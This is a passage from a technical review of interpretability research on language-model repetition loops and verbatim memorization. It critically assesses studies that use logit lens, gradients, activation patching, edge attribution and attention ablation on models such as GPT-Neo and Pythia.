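$$x_{t+1}=\arg\max_x P(x\mid x_{t-1},x_t)$$

The process reaches a fixed point when it arrives at a token that keeps following itself, such as a newline after a newline. Vera Zúñiga ran it from 96 starting pairs per model and recorded the share that ended at a fixed point. A model counts as a "funnel" if at least 30% of the starts end at a fixed point and at least 30% end at the same token. Eight of the 17 models were funnels, and they came from seven model families and five training corpora.

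The most useful comparison is among models trained on the same corpus, the Pile:

| Model | Most common endpoint | Starts ending there | Starts ending at any fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | newline | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | "side" | 46.4% | 5.2% |
| RWKV-4 169M | newline | 47.4% | 0% |
| Mamba-130M | "The" | 57.3% | 0% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | newline | 53.6% | 0% |

Of Pythia, GPT-Neo, RWKV and Mamba, only Pythia is a funnel. Architecture alone doesn't explain the difference, since RWKV and Mamba are recurrent models but GPT-Neo is a transformer like Pythia. Size doesn't explain it either, since all the Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters were funnels and none of the GPT-Neo models from 125 million to 2.7 billion were.

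In GPT-Neo 1.3B, over half of the starts led to a newline, but none stayed there. Vera Zúñiga therefore separates how often the process reaches a token from whether that token then follows itself. The corpus may well determine how often a token is reached, but whether it repeats must depend on something else that differs between the families. This could be the tokenizer, the order of the data or the training schedule, none of which the census holds constant.

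The census also tested the inflow account and did not support it once token frequency was controlled for. The most common endpoint was in the top tenth for inflow in 12 of 13 usable models, but most high-inflow tokens are also frequent. Compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, the typical endpoint ranked only at the 32nd percentile for inflow. Li and colleagues had also found that high inflow alone was not what mattered.

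Vera Zúñiga states that an observational comparison can't refute an experiment that changes the training data. Comparing Pythia with the version trained on a deduplicated Pile would be a natural test, and at 410 million parameters both were funnels (45.8% and 42.7%). But the deduplicated corpus is smaller, so the model trained on it went through it about 1.45 times and saw much of it twice. Pythia is also the only funnel among the Pile-trained families, so the census can't show that the split would be the same on another corpus.

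A larger limitation is that the test hardly resembles normal generation. When the window grew from two tokens to 16, the share of fixed points fell to zero in four of six models, and putting nine tokens of text in front could change a model's class. Fixed points are loops of a single token, while the spontaneous loops in the larger Pythia models were about 25 tokens long. Any model, including the low-scoring GPT-Neo, must eventually loop if it generates deterministically and sees only two tokens, because there are finitely many token pairs. Vera Zúñiga did not check how the scores relate to repetition in generated text.

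### What keeps a loop going

Repeated text seems to sustain a loop, whatever started it. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that some attention heads lock onto the most recent stretch of a looping text. They used prompts designed to cause loops, such as instructions to draft, correct and expand a text recursively, and Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B looped in 93.5% to 100% of runs.

A model normally caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. When LoopGuard detects a persistent loop in the output, it deletes the repeated stretch from this cache, along with much of the older context. It keeps the beginning of the prompt and a thin sample of the rest. LoopGuard reduced the loop rate to between 1.3% and 2.7%. Pruning the cache continually, without waiting for a loop, only reduced it to 79.8%, so a shorter context alone doesn't explain the effect.

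The deletion doesn't change the weights, so the result is good evidence that loops persist because the model can attend to the repeated text. Xu and colleagues also blame the reuse of cached states, but a full cache holds the same keys and values the model would otherwise recompute, so the loop would continue without it. Caching can make looping worse when a program saves memory by keeping only the tokens that receive the most attention, because in a loop these tend to be the repeated ones. One such method raised the loop rate on the recursive task from 93.5% to 99.8% in Qwen and from 94.7% to 100% in Llama.

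LoopGuard intervened 4.8 times per text on average, so removing the repeated stretch evidently ends a loop but leaves the model prone to starting another. The measured loop rate may also make LoopGuard look somewhat better than it is, because a run counted as a loop only if it continued almost to the 2,500-token limit.

### What a detector trained on copied passages would find

Slonski's repetition detectors were trained on text that repeats an earlier passage. They should detect prompted copying, and probably also a spontaneous loop after several cycles, when the text contains exact copies and the model's internal activity looks more like it does during prompted copying. The *Qwen-Scope* features respond to both endless loops and harmless copying, which is some evidence for this overlap.

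The start of a spontaneous loop is harder to detect. If the detector relies on signals from specialized copying heads, it could miss the first cycles, when activity is spread over many heads. If it mainly tracks the model's certainty, it might catch them but would also respond to confident predictions that involve no repetition. Either way, it would have nothing to detect before the first copy, when the model may already be short of relevant context. One could test this by running the detector on freely generated loops and scoring each cycle separately, with equally confident text that doesn't repeat as a control.

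## Tracing recited paragraphs with gradients and patching

A model stuck in a repetition loop copies text from its context, but a recited paragraph has to come from the weights. The simplest case to trace is a single memorized word at the end of a familiar phrase.

### How a memorized word rises through the layers

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues studied English idioms in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022). "Crying over spilt" could sensibly end in "water" or "juice", so a model that predicts "milk" has very probably memorized the phrase. To make this inference safer, they removed idioms with fewer than four words, since "break a" has many ordinary endings. They also removed idioms whose last word a model could guess from part of the prompt or from a related word, as "cats" suggests "dogs" in "it's raining cats and dogs". GPT-2 Medium completed 364 of the remaining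 814 idioms.

They then read the residual vector after every layer as if it were the last one. If *h*_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and *E* is the matrix that turns residual vectors into logits, the layer's provisional prediction is

$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}(E\,h_\ell)$$

For each idiom, Haviv and colleagues tracked the word that the model finally predicts. In memorized idioms, the lower layers raise this word from a rank in the thousands to near the top, but its probability stays very small. In GPT-2 Large, the probability is still below 0.1 at layer 20. The upper layers then raise it sharply, to more than 0.6 on average. For other idioms and for short Wikipedia passages, the two stages are much less distinct, and the final probability is only about 0.2. The same two stages appear in BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and in 786 facts that GPT-2 Medium completes correctly.

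The late rise in confidence is weak evidence about memorization. A memorized idiom has one correct ending and a Wikipedia phrase usually has many, so the upper layers may raise confidence in any easily predicted word. The early promotion of the word is more interesting, but its timing is uncertain because a layer may already contain the answer in a form that *E* can't decode.

Haviv and colleagues therefore also intervened on GPT-2 Medium as it processed 100 memorized idioms. They set every feed-forward neuron to zero except the ten that contributed most, in up to three consecutive layers at a time. The effect was large in the lowest layers, fell steeply over the first ten, and was small in the upper layers. Zeroing these neurons in the first layer changed the prediction for every idiom.

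This result is consistent with early retrieval, but removing most of a feed-forward block early in the model also distorts the input to every later layer. Haviv and colleagues don't report the same intervention on ordinary text, which might have been just as sensitive to it. Studies that switch off whole attention blocks also differ on whether early or late layers matter more.

### Gradients for 442 memorized paragraphs

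In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) moved from single words to whole paragraphs. They took paragraphs from the Pile and removed those that contained words such as "license", "copyright" and "software", as well as those in which fewer than half the tokens were distinct. They then gave GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model, the first 50 tokens of each of the remaining 13,450 paragraphs and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. The model recited 442 paragraphs perfectly. It diverged from the original within about ten tokens on another 12,422, which formed the non-memorized group. The filter removed much of the boilerplate that dominated Slonski's memorized tokens, although newsletter sign-ups and a baseball trademark notice remained.

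To look for the weights involved, they used gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes when the weight changes slightly. For each component *c* in layer *l*, the score is the largest absolute gradient among its weights:

$$\Delta_{l,c}=\max_d\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_{l,c,d}}\right|$$

*L* is the average loss over the last 50 tokens, and *d* runs over the component's individual weights. Each layer has 50 components, made up of four matrices for each of the 12 attention heads and two for the feed-forward block. Because the score uses only the maximum, a single unusual weight can put a whole matrix at the top of the ranking.

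Stoehr and colleagues report in their abstract, main text and conclusion that memorized paragraphs have larger gradients in the lower layers. They repeat this in an appendix caption, where they add that the gradients of memorized paragraphs are smaller overall. The caption of their main gradient plot instead links memorized paragraphs with lower gradients in the lower layers, which is probably a mistake.

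Memorized paragraphs have smaller overall gradients because the model assigns their tokens high probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is *p* − 1, where *p* is the token's probability. At *p* = 0.99 this is only −0.01, so little gradient reaches any part of the model. The distinguishing feature of memorized paragraphs is how their gradients are distributed over the layers, and partly memorized paragraphs fall between memorized and non-memorized ones.

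Gradients measure sensitivity, though, and a sensitive weight need not store anything. Stoehr and colleagues also did not compare the memorized paragraphs with unmemorized text that the model predicts equally well, so the shift towards lower layers could occur with any confident prediction.

They then repeated the analysis with a contrastive objective, which training would try to minimize:

$$-L(x^{M};\theta)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big((x^{N};\theta),(x^{N};\theta_0)\big)$$

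The first term rewards a higher loss on a memorized paragraph *x*^M. The second penalizes any change in the model's predictions for a batch of non-memorized paragraphs *x*^N. *D*_KL measures how far the predictions under the current weights θ have moved from those under the original weights θ₀, and it is zero when the predictions are the same.

Both analyses gave the highest score to the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (the second layer, since layers and heads are numbered from zero). But the second analysis adds little to the first if Stoehr and colleagues computed the scores at the original weights, as they appear to have done. At those weights, *D*_KL is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, which leaves only the gradient of the loss on memorized paragraphs with its sign reversed. The score ignores signs, so the two calculations are nearly the same.

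### A head that attends to rare words

Head 2 attends more to rarer tokens. In a paragraph inviting readers to subscribe to a political newsletter, it attends to words like "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads in the layer attend to punctuation and common words. Stoehr and colleagues ranked the tokens of every paragraph from rarest to most common and added up the head's attention at each rank. The correlation between attention and frequency was −0.97. That correlation is for totals over thousands of paragraphs, so the relationship for individual tokens must be weaker.

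They suggest that the model may combine a paragraph's rare words into a signature and use it to look up the stored text. This is plausible, because rare words identify a passage much better than common ones. But they calculated the correlation over all the paragraphs, the great majority of which were not memorized. The head evidently collects rare words whether or not a paragraph is memorized, like head A in the invented model, which carries information about the context but stores no continuation. They also did not switch the head off by itself, so they have not shown that recitation depends on it.

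Recitation can depend heavily on a few words in the prompt. In another experiment, Stoehr and colleagues replaced each token in the first half of a paragraph, one at a time, with a random token. Replacing "email" in the newsletter paragraph reduced the number of correctly recited tokens from 50 to about 5, even though the word was some 20 tokens before the point where the model began to write. The model instead wrote a different but sensible newsletter notice.

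Most replacements did much less. On average, they disrupted memorized paragraphs less than they disrupted the model's own continuations of non-memorized paragraphs. The model's certainty alone could explain this difference, because a small disturbance can easily reverse a choice between two nearly equal candidates, but not one the model makes with a probability of 0.99.

The disruptive words seem to be the same kind of words that attract head 2, but the evidence is mostly a handful of examples. As a more direct test, Stoehr and colleagues used activation patching on 50 pairs, each consisting of a memorized paragraph and a version with its most disruptive token replaced. They exchanged activations at that token and measured the loss where the two continuations first differed. They write that patching points to other components, but in their closing discussion they say that their methods largely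 agree.

The patching result therefore neither supports the case for head 2 nor counts strongly against it. The experiment patched only at the position of the replaced token. The head carries information from rare words to later positions, so patching only at the earlier position could miss its contribution.

### Unlearning with 0.1% of the weights

Stoehr and colleagues also tested whether the high-gradient weights could be used to remove memorized paragraphs. They trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients for ten steps on the contrastive objective. This removed more of the memorized text than training all the weights, and changed the other continuations less. Training a random 0.1% of the weights did not work.

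The comparison with random weights is less informative than it looks. They used the Adam optimizer, which initially moves every weight by about the same amount η, whatever the size of its gradient. If *S* is the set of trained weights and *g_i* is the gradient for weight *i*, the first step changes the objective by about

$$-\eta\sum_{i\in S}|g_i|$$

The set with the largest gradients gives the fastest unlearning by construction. Unlearning with a random set would start much more slowly even if the paragraphs were stored evenly throughout the model. The test shows that changing a small set of weights is enough to disrupt recitation, but the text may still be stored elsewhere.

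The test also does not isolate head 2. GPT-Neo 125M has about 85 million weights in its attention and feed-forward blocks, so the 0.1% that were trained come to about 85,000. The head's value matrix has only about 49,000, so at least 36,000 of the trained weights are outside it. Later work sometimes wrongly describes this experiment as fine-tuning a single head.

Stoehr and colleagues found it easier to make the model forget a memorized continuation than to replace it with a chosen alternative. Whether finding the right weights makes such editing easier is a separate question.

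### Prompts for starting and for continuing

Lasy and colleagues used the same model and the same division into 50 + 50 tokens, but looked for connections between components rather than for weights. They took the shortened Wikipedia prompts that leave the model one token away from reciting, a point they identified by a large drop in BLEU score. From these they built two sets of prompt pairs, each pair consisting of a "clean" and a "corrupted" prompt.

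One set concerns how a recitation starts. A clean prompt describes a South Korean fencer and ends at the word "fencer". The training text continues with a full stop, but the model predicts "who". The corrupted prompt describes a South Korean sprinter whose entry the model has not memorized, and here the model predicts a full stop. Lasy and colleagues used the model's own representations to choose corrupted prompts similar to the clean ones.

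In the other set, which concerns continuing, both prompts begin with the same shortened text, but the clean one adds the true next token and the corrupted one adds the token the model would have chosen. For example, in the entry on the Polish weightlifter, the full stop leads to "He" and "who" leads to "competed".

### Estimating thousands of patches from gradients

Patching activations from one prompt in each pair into the other shows which connections change the prediction. A connection, or edge, is the contribution of one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*), and Lasy and colleagues' percentages imply the same number for GPT-Neo 125M. Patching each edge separately would therefore require tens of thousands of runs per pair.

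Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the estimate is

$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial v_{\text{in}}}$$

Here *z_u* is the output of *u* on the clean prompt and *z′_u* is its output on the corrupted one, so the bracket is the change a patch would make. The gradient is the rate at which the measure *L* changes with the input of *v* on the clean prompt *x*. The product of the bracket and the gradient approximates the effect of the patch. The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all edges.

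The approximation fails if the gradient is zero at the clean prompt. Suppose *L* is the output of a neuron that passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. If its input is −1 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one, patching raises the output from 0 to 3. But the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimated effect is 4 × 0 = 0.

Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over *m* inputs between the corrupted and clean prompts. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, scores each edge as

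$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\!\left(x'+\frac km(x-x')\right)}{\partial v_{\text{in}}}$$

In this formula *x* and *x′* are the token embeddings of the two prompts, the vectors the model starts from. At *k* = *m* the blended input is the clean prompt, and smaller values of *k* bring it closer to the corrupted one. With *m* = 5, the value Lasy and colleagues used, the neuron's input in the example would take the values 2.2, 1.4, 0.6, −0.2 and −1. The neuron's gradient is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the other two. The average is 0.6, so the estimate is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, much closer to the true effect of 3.

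These are still estimates. On the six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tested in GPT-2 Small, circuits based on actual patching were sometimes more faithful than those based on either approximation. Lasy and colleagues did not check their circuits against edge-by-edge patching, but recommend doing so in future work.

### How small the circuits are

Lasy and colleagues ranked the edges by score and searched for the smallest set that met their 85% faithfulness threshold. The circuit for starting a recitation had 141 edges (0.43% of the total), and the circuit for continuing one had 14 (0.04%). Random sets of edges had almost no effect.

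But the circuit for starting a recitation is compact only by one measure and in one direction of patching. The 141-edge circuit reproduces the change in the difference between the logits of the memorized token and the token the model would otherwise choose. To reproduce the change in the memorized token's own logit, Lasy and colleagues needed 1,923 or 3,769 edges, depending on how they scored the edges. For patching in the opposite direction, they needed 1,923 or 5,614, up to 17% of the model's edges.

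They then used the 141-edge starting circuit on the continuation pairs. The table shows how often the memorized next token was the model's top prediction. "Noising" inserts activations from the corrupted prompt into the clean run at these edges, and "denoising" does the reverse.

| Source of the text | Clean prompt | Clean, after noising | Corrupted prompt | Corrupted, after denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
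| Wikipedia | 97.4% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 68.9% |
| GitHub | 77.6% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 50.0% |
| Enron emails | 86.4% | 3.3% | 19.6% | 51.5% |
| Common Crawl | 90.5% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 47.4% |

On Wikipedia, noising 141 edges removes the memorized token as effectively as using the corrupted prompt, but the model then predicts the token from the diverging path in only 61% of cases, compared with 95% for the corrupted prompt. In at least a quarter of cases, it predicts neither token. Denoising often, but far from always, returns the model to the memorized path.

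Lasy and colleagues conclude that preventing memorization works across different kinds of text, while inducing it depends more on the context. The 141-edge circuit shows only a modest difference between corpora, as denoising recovers about 66% of the gap between the corrupted and clean prompts on Wikipedia and between 48% and 59% on the others. The 14-edge circuit is much weaker at inducing memorization and raises accuracy on Common Crawl only from 5.2% to 23.8%.

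Transfer from continuing to starting was also weaker, with the 14-edge circuit reproducing 41% of the effect on the pairs for starting. The circuit reduced the logits of both the memorized token and its rival, but it reduced the rival's more. Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence that starting and continuing use different mechanisms.

Part of the asymmetry comes from circuit size. They also found another circuit on the pairs for continuing that happens to have 141 edges too, and it reproduced 73% of the effect on the pairs for starting. The fair comparison is therefore about 100% in one direction and 73% in the other, which still favours their conclusion, but by much less.

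### What the prompt pairs compare

Pairs of prompts that differ only in recall are hard to build. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that such pairs are straightforward for template-based tasks but much harder for natural behaviour. In the continuation pairs, the two prompts end in different tokens, and the next word always depends on the one before it. "He" naturally follows a full stop and "competed" naturally follows "who", whether or not the model has memorized the athlete's entry. So the 14 edges may just carry the identity of the last token to the output.

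Another problem with the pairs for starting is that the model isn't reciting anything when it predicts the desired full stop after the corrupted prompt. Patching from this prompt could therefore identify what makes GPT-Neo prefer a full stop to "who" in a short biography, rather than what makes it recall this particular one. Running the same analysis on athletes whose entries the model has not memorized would show how much of each circuit is specific to memorization.

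The circuits also failed when Lasy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from the paired prompt. For the starting circuit, the difference between the two logits had reached 4.1 with noising, but it reached only 1.0 with zeros and about 2.3 with averages. For the continuing circuit, the model almost never produced either of the expected tokens, with all accuracies between 0% and 0.15%.

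Lasy and colleagues point out that substituting zeros or averages can create activations unlike any that normally occur in the model. This plausibly explains some of the failure. But we would also expect such a complete breakdown if the 14 edges carry the last token, since the model can hardly predict the next token without it.

### A small trigger and widespread storage

Lasy and colleagues propose that a compact trigger determines when the model uses memorized text, and that the text itself is stored throughout the model. This would explain why they could stop a recitation by intervening on a few edges, while Stoehr and colleagues found memorized paragraphs harder to disrupt and to unlearn than other text.

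The two findings don't really conflict, because Stoehr and colleagues compared memorized with non-memorized paragraphs, while Lasy and colleagues compared stopping a recitation with starting one. Both studies also include cases in which a small change was enough to stop a recitation. In Stoehr and colleagues' model, replacing the single word "email" did so.

Circuit analysis would tend to find a small circuit even if the model had no compact trigger, though such a trigger is plausible. Two very similar prompts produce very similar activations in most of the model, and an edge whose activation barely changes gets a score near zero. The method therefore finds the route by which a small difference between prompts reaches the output. Whatever supplies the remaining 40 or so words of the passage may be active in both runs and so be left out of the circuit.

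*Reason to Rote* gives some indirect evidence of how much the choice of prompts matters. It applies edge attribution patching to memorized wrong answers, but pairs each problem with a randomly chosen one. For addition, the circuit for memorized answers has very many edges. It often includes the whole circuit for correct calculation, which fits the overlap with ordinary addition that the paper found in single neurons. Less similar prompts may well be one reason for the larger circuit, though the task is very different from reciting a paragraph.

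*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) provides the best support for distributed storage. They replaced the model's internal state at the words that trigger a recitation with the state from a different input, and measured how much each later token depended on the original state. If that state encoded the whole passage, every later token should depend on it. According to Dentan and colleagues' summary, the trigger instead encodes some influential tokens of the continuation in the lower layers, and the model fills the gaps with its general knowledge of language. A passage would then have several triggers and no single stored copy.

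This makes the distinction between trigger and storage less sharp than Lasy and colleagues suggest. A trigger that already encodes some of the later words is also part of the storage. And if ordinary language ability supplies the remaining words, no component would contain them in a form specific to the passage.

Lasy and colleagues' paper doesn't name the heads in its circuits, so readers can't tell whether the circuits contain Stoehr and colleagues' head 2. Lasy and colleagues chose GPT-Neo 125M partly to allow such comparisons, and their code is public, so someone could run it and list the heads.

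Even then, the head's absence would prove little, because both prompts in the pairs for continuing contain the same names and other rare words. A head that collects rare words would produce nearly the same output in both runs and get a low score, even if the model couldn't recite the paragraph without it. The pairs for starting are a better test because their two prompts describe different athletes, but the head could appear there simply because it responds to the different names.

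### Memorized passages in larger models

Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may distribute memorization differently, and no one appears to have repeated their circuit analysis on one. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, come closest with a gradient analysis of Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They took checkpoints saved during training, simulated a further training step on a passage, and measured how much each weight's change lowered the loss on the same passage. To a good approximation the total effect is

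$$\Delta L\approx-\sum_i\Phi_i\,u_i$$

where Φ*ᵢ* is the gradient of the loss for weight *i*, and *uᵢ* is the amount that training subtracts from the weight. Because the effect is a sum, each layer has its own share. (Eichin and colleagues make the calculation exact by averaging the gradient along the path of the update.)

The shares were largest in the lower layers, in agreement with Haviv and Stoehr and their colleagues, and the feed-forward blocks contributed most. But when Eichin and colleagues ranked individual weights outside the embeddings by their effect, most of the top weights belonged to attention. In Pythia 1B, setting the top 0.002% to zero stopped recitation of the sampled passages, with little effect on comparison text.

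In models with up to 1 billion parameters, removing a single head had almost the same effect. In one case, setting the weights of head 0 in layer 0 to zero left only 6 of 64 sampled passages extractable. The loss on comparison passages rose by about 0.25, which multiplies perplexity by 1.28. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, so a single head may have this role only in small models.

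The drop to 6 passages probably exaggerates the head's importance for memory. A passage counts only if the model gets all 32 tokens right, so moderate damage to every prediction can look like an almost complete loss of memory. If removing a head left each token with an independent 93% chance of being correct, the model would recite only about 10% of the passages (0.93³²). Eichin and colleagues also chose the weights and heads using the same passages on which they measured the effect. A test on other memorized passages would show whether the head supports recitation in general.

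For shorter memorized answers, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) points to feed-forward blocks. It studies Qwen models that seem to have seen benchmark questions in training, patching activations from a version trained further with misleading rewards into the original model. Patching feed-forward blocks restored much more accuracy than patching attention heads, and a Llama model showed no such effect. But a benchmark answer can be a single number, so this is weak evidence about how a model tracks its position in a long passage.

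### What a single neuron could add

Slonski's neuron indicates when Pythia 1B is processing memorized text, but his method could not distinguish starting a recitation from continuing one. The memorized passages he picked by hand and his ten-token rule both favour recitation that is already under way.

If Haviv and colleagues' two stages also occur in Pythia, the memorized word may already be among the top candidates by layer 10, where the neuron is. The neuron would then respond to the result of a search that earlier layers had already done.

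Lasy and colleagues' method of shortening prompts could show what the neuron responds to. One would first need to find the points where Pythia 1B stops reciting, since GPT-Neo's will be different. At each point, one would record the neuron's activation before the next token, after the true token, and after the token Pythia would have chosen. If the activation is in the memorized range all three times, the neuron is responding to familiar text, whether or not the model recites it. If the activation enters that range only after the true token, the neuron tracks recitation more closely, but only once recitation has begun. The neuron would be useful as a warning only if its activation before the next token differed between prompts that lead the model to recite and slightly shorter ones that don't.

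## Switching off attention heads and layers

Lasy and colleagues' circuits depend on which prompts they paired. Switching off a whole attention block or head avoids this problem, because researchers can compare the altered model with the original on the same text. As with any ablation, it is hard to tell a loss of recitation from general damage to the model.

### Bypassing attention one block at a time

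Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, tested two GPT-Neo models (1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters) and four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion). For each family, they collected 15,000 training passages, over 90% of which the models recite. They then took one block at a time and made every position attend only to itself:

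$$\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j\;\longrightarrow\;v_i$$

Here *aᵢⱼ* is the attention from position *i* to position *j*, and *vⱼ* is the value at position *j*. After the change, no information moves between positions in that block, but the block's feed-forward part works as before. Menta and colleagues preferred this to setting the attention output to zero, which changes the residual vectors so much that the model produces gibberish.

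When Menta and colleagues bypassed a block in the last quarter of the model (layers 18 to 24 in GPT-Neo 1.3B), recitation fell substantially and scores on five language and reasoning benchmarks barely changed. Bypassing an early block almost eliminated recitation, but benchmark accuracy also fell to the level of guessing. Bypassing late blocks had less effect in larger models. They conclude that attention in the deeper blocks is mainly responsible for memorization, while the earlier blocks support general ability.

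They also bypassed a quarter of the blocks at once. Exact recitation fell to nearly zero whichever quarter they chose, so it evidently needs attention throughout the model. Bypassing the last quarter lowered benchmark scores the least, which is the only reason to prefer bypassing the late blocks.

Small errors affect those scores much less than they affect a recitation test. In PIQA, for example, a model has to choose the better of two solutions to an everyday problem, and a slightly damaged model will usually still choose correctly. In an exact-match test, small errors add up, as they may have done when Eichin and colleagues removed a single head. If the models had an independent 97% chance of getting each token right, they would recite only 38% of the 32-token continuations used for Pythia and 22% of the 50-token ones used for GPT-Neo. Menta and colleagues also counted partial matches,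 but they used the same strict position-by-position score as Lasy and colleagues.

A fairer control would count how many of the model's own continuations of ordinary prompts stay the same word for word after the bypass. Menta and colleagues report no such comparison. They find that the bypass harms performance less on PIQA and ARC-Easy, which they class as reasoning tasks, than on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, which they class as language understanding tasks. Their suggestion that many blocks contribute almost exclusively to memorization is too strong, because a block can matter for understanding language without affecting those two reasoning tasks.

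### A bound on the damage

Menta and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for why early blocks matter more to general ability. If *v* is the normal output of a block at the last position, they show that

$$\lVert v_{\text{bypass}}-v\rVert\le(1+\lVert W\rVert)\,M\,(1-\alpha)+\lVert\epsilon_{\text{bypass}}-\epsilon\rVert$$

Here α is the attention that the last position normally gives itself, and *M* is the largest distance between its input vector and that of any earlier position. *W* is a linear approximation of the feed-forward block, and the ε terms are the errors of that approximation. The bypass replaces a weighted average of all the vectors with the last vector, which moves the result by at most *M*(1 − α). The feed-forward block can increase this change by at most ‖*W*‖ times that amount, apart from the error terms. If the last position already attends only to itself, α is 1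 and the bypass changes nothing apart from the error terms.

A change in one block passes through the next, which can multiply it by up to (1 + ‖*W*‖)(1 + α), where *W* and α belong to the next block. If ‖*W*‖ is 1, α is 0.2 and *M* is 1 in both blocks, and we ignore the errors, the bound is 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6 for bypassing the later block and 1.6 × 2 × 1.2 = 3.84 for bypassing the earlier one.

However, these are upper limits, and a larger limit does not imply a larger change. The order of the limits can also reverse if *M* is 3 in the later block, where the bound is then 4.8. The derivation follows a change at the last position only, although the bypass alters every position. Most importantly, it applies equally to memorized text and other text, so at best it explains why late interventions are gentler, but not why recitation would be more sensitive to them than ordinary prediction.

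### Early against late layers

Other studies instead found heads linked to memorization in the first layers of the model. Stoehr and colleagues identified one in the second layer of GPT-Neo 125M, and Eichin and colleagues stopped most recitation in Pythia 1B by removing one in the first layer.

Part of the disagreement comes from how much of the model each study disabled. Menta and colleagues also found that early attention is necessary for recitation, but their bypass disabled every head in a block, and the model collapsed. Eichin and colleagues removed one early head, which only moderately harmed the model's performance on ordinary text. An early block could well contain one head that matters especially for recitation and others that the model needs for any sentence, and bypassing the whole block can't separate their effects.

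Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning as a Defense*, compared the effects of pruning early and late layers in Pythia models, which they did by setting the smallest weights to zero. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, pruning the first quarter of the layers reduced the share of their sample that the model recited from 1.8% to 0.8%, and pruning the last quarter reduced it to 0.7%. This is only weak evidence that both ends matter, because the paper gives two baselines for the same unpruned 410-million-parameter model, about 1.5% and 0.5%, and that gap is far larger than any difference between early and late pruning.

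### Kinds of memorization in attention patterns

Dentan and colleagues propose that early and late layers handle different kinds of memorization. To test this, they treated attention as an image. For a 64-token passage, each head's attention weights form a 64 × 64 grid showing how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. They combined the heads in each layer into a single grid, then trained convolutional networks, which are widely used to recognize images, to sort passages into categories. If a set of categories corresponds to real differences in attention, the networks should easily learn to sort passages into it.

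Dentan and colleagues began with three kinds of memorized passage proposed by Prashanth and colleagues (2024). "Recited" passages occur more than five times in the training data, "reconstructed" ones follow a repeating or otherwise predictable pattern, and "recollected" ones are the rest. Non-memorized text is the fourth category. Dentan and colleagues scored each category by F1, which combines the share of its passages that the networks find with the share of passages they assign to it that belong there. The lowest score was 64.7%, for recollected passages.

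They then tried 54 ways of dividing up the passages, using Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The best had only three categories and a lowest F1 of 89.0%:

- *Guess* covers memorized passages whose continuation is largely predictable from the opening, because it follows a pattern or shares at least about half its wording with the opening.
- *Recall* covers all other memorized passages.
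- *Non-memorized* covers passages that the model does not continue word for word.

Three categories are easier to learn than four, but this division still scores higher after a correction for chance (83.6%, against 63.7% for the best set of four). It does not use the number of copies in the training data. Dentan and colleagues infer that duplication makes memorization more likely but does not produce a different attention mechanism.

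To find out which layers matter, they traced each classification back to the attention weights. For a passage *s* from category *t*, they computed

$$C[s]=B[s\to t]-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{u\neq t}B[s\to u]$$

where *B*[*s* → *u*] marks the attention weights that could push the network towards category *u*, and *N* is the number of categories. The subtraction removes features that would support any category, such as the attention every token gives itself. They kept the positive values, weighted them by the actual attention and averaged over many passages.

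In Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, the weights that identify Guess passages are concentrated in the lower layers and peak at layer 6. These weights form diagonal stripes that link the continuation to similar text in the opening. The weights that identify Recall passages peak in the final layer, where each token attends to the few tokens just before it. Non-memorized text depends more on the middle layers.

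Dentan and colleagues use this to reconcile the earlier results. They found that 54% of Stoehr and colleagues' passages were code. Code's strict syntax makes the continuation easy to guess, so the early head may mostly reflect guessing. On this account, Menta and colleagues disrupted Recall by bypassing the last blocks, but left intact the middle layers that handle ordinary text.

This is an attractive explanation, but Eichin and colleagues' results count against it. They excluded code and passages with repeated parts, so most of their examples were ordinary prose, and they still found the greatest sensitivity in the lower layers. Easily guessed text therefore can't be the whole reason for the early-layer findings. (Removing their first-layer head stopped most recited and recollected passages alike, which does fit the claim that duplication produces no separate mechanism.)

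The result for Guess also follows partly from the definition. When a passage's ending resembles its opening, induction heads match the two and produce diagonal stripes like these. The networks may therefore be detecting in-context repetition, which would occur whether or not the model had memorized the passage.

Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that their localization is indirect. The networks identify attention patterns that distinguish the categories, which is the same kind of evidence as finding a neuron that separates memorized from ordinary text. They suggest ablating attention separately for each category of passage. If their account is right, bypassing the last blocks should prevent the model from reproducing Recall passages much more often than it does for Guess passages.

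### Pruning heads that ordinary text does not need

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose heads without using any memorized text. They gave each head a switch and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The training minimized

$$\max\left(0,\;L_{\text{gated}}-L_{\text{orig}}-\log r\right)+\lambda\sum_h\sigma(\alpha_h)$$

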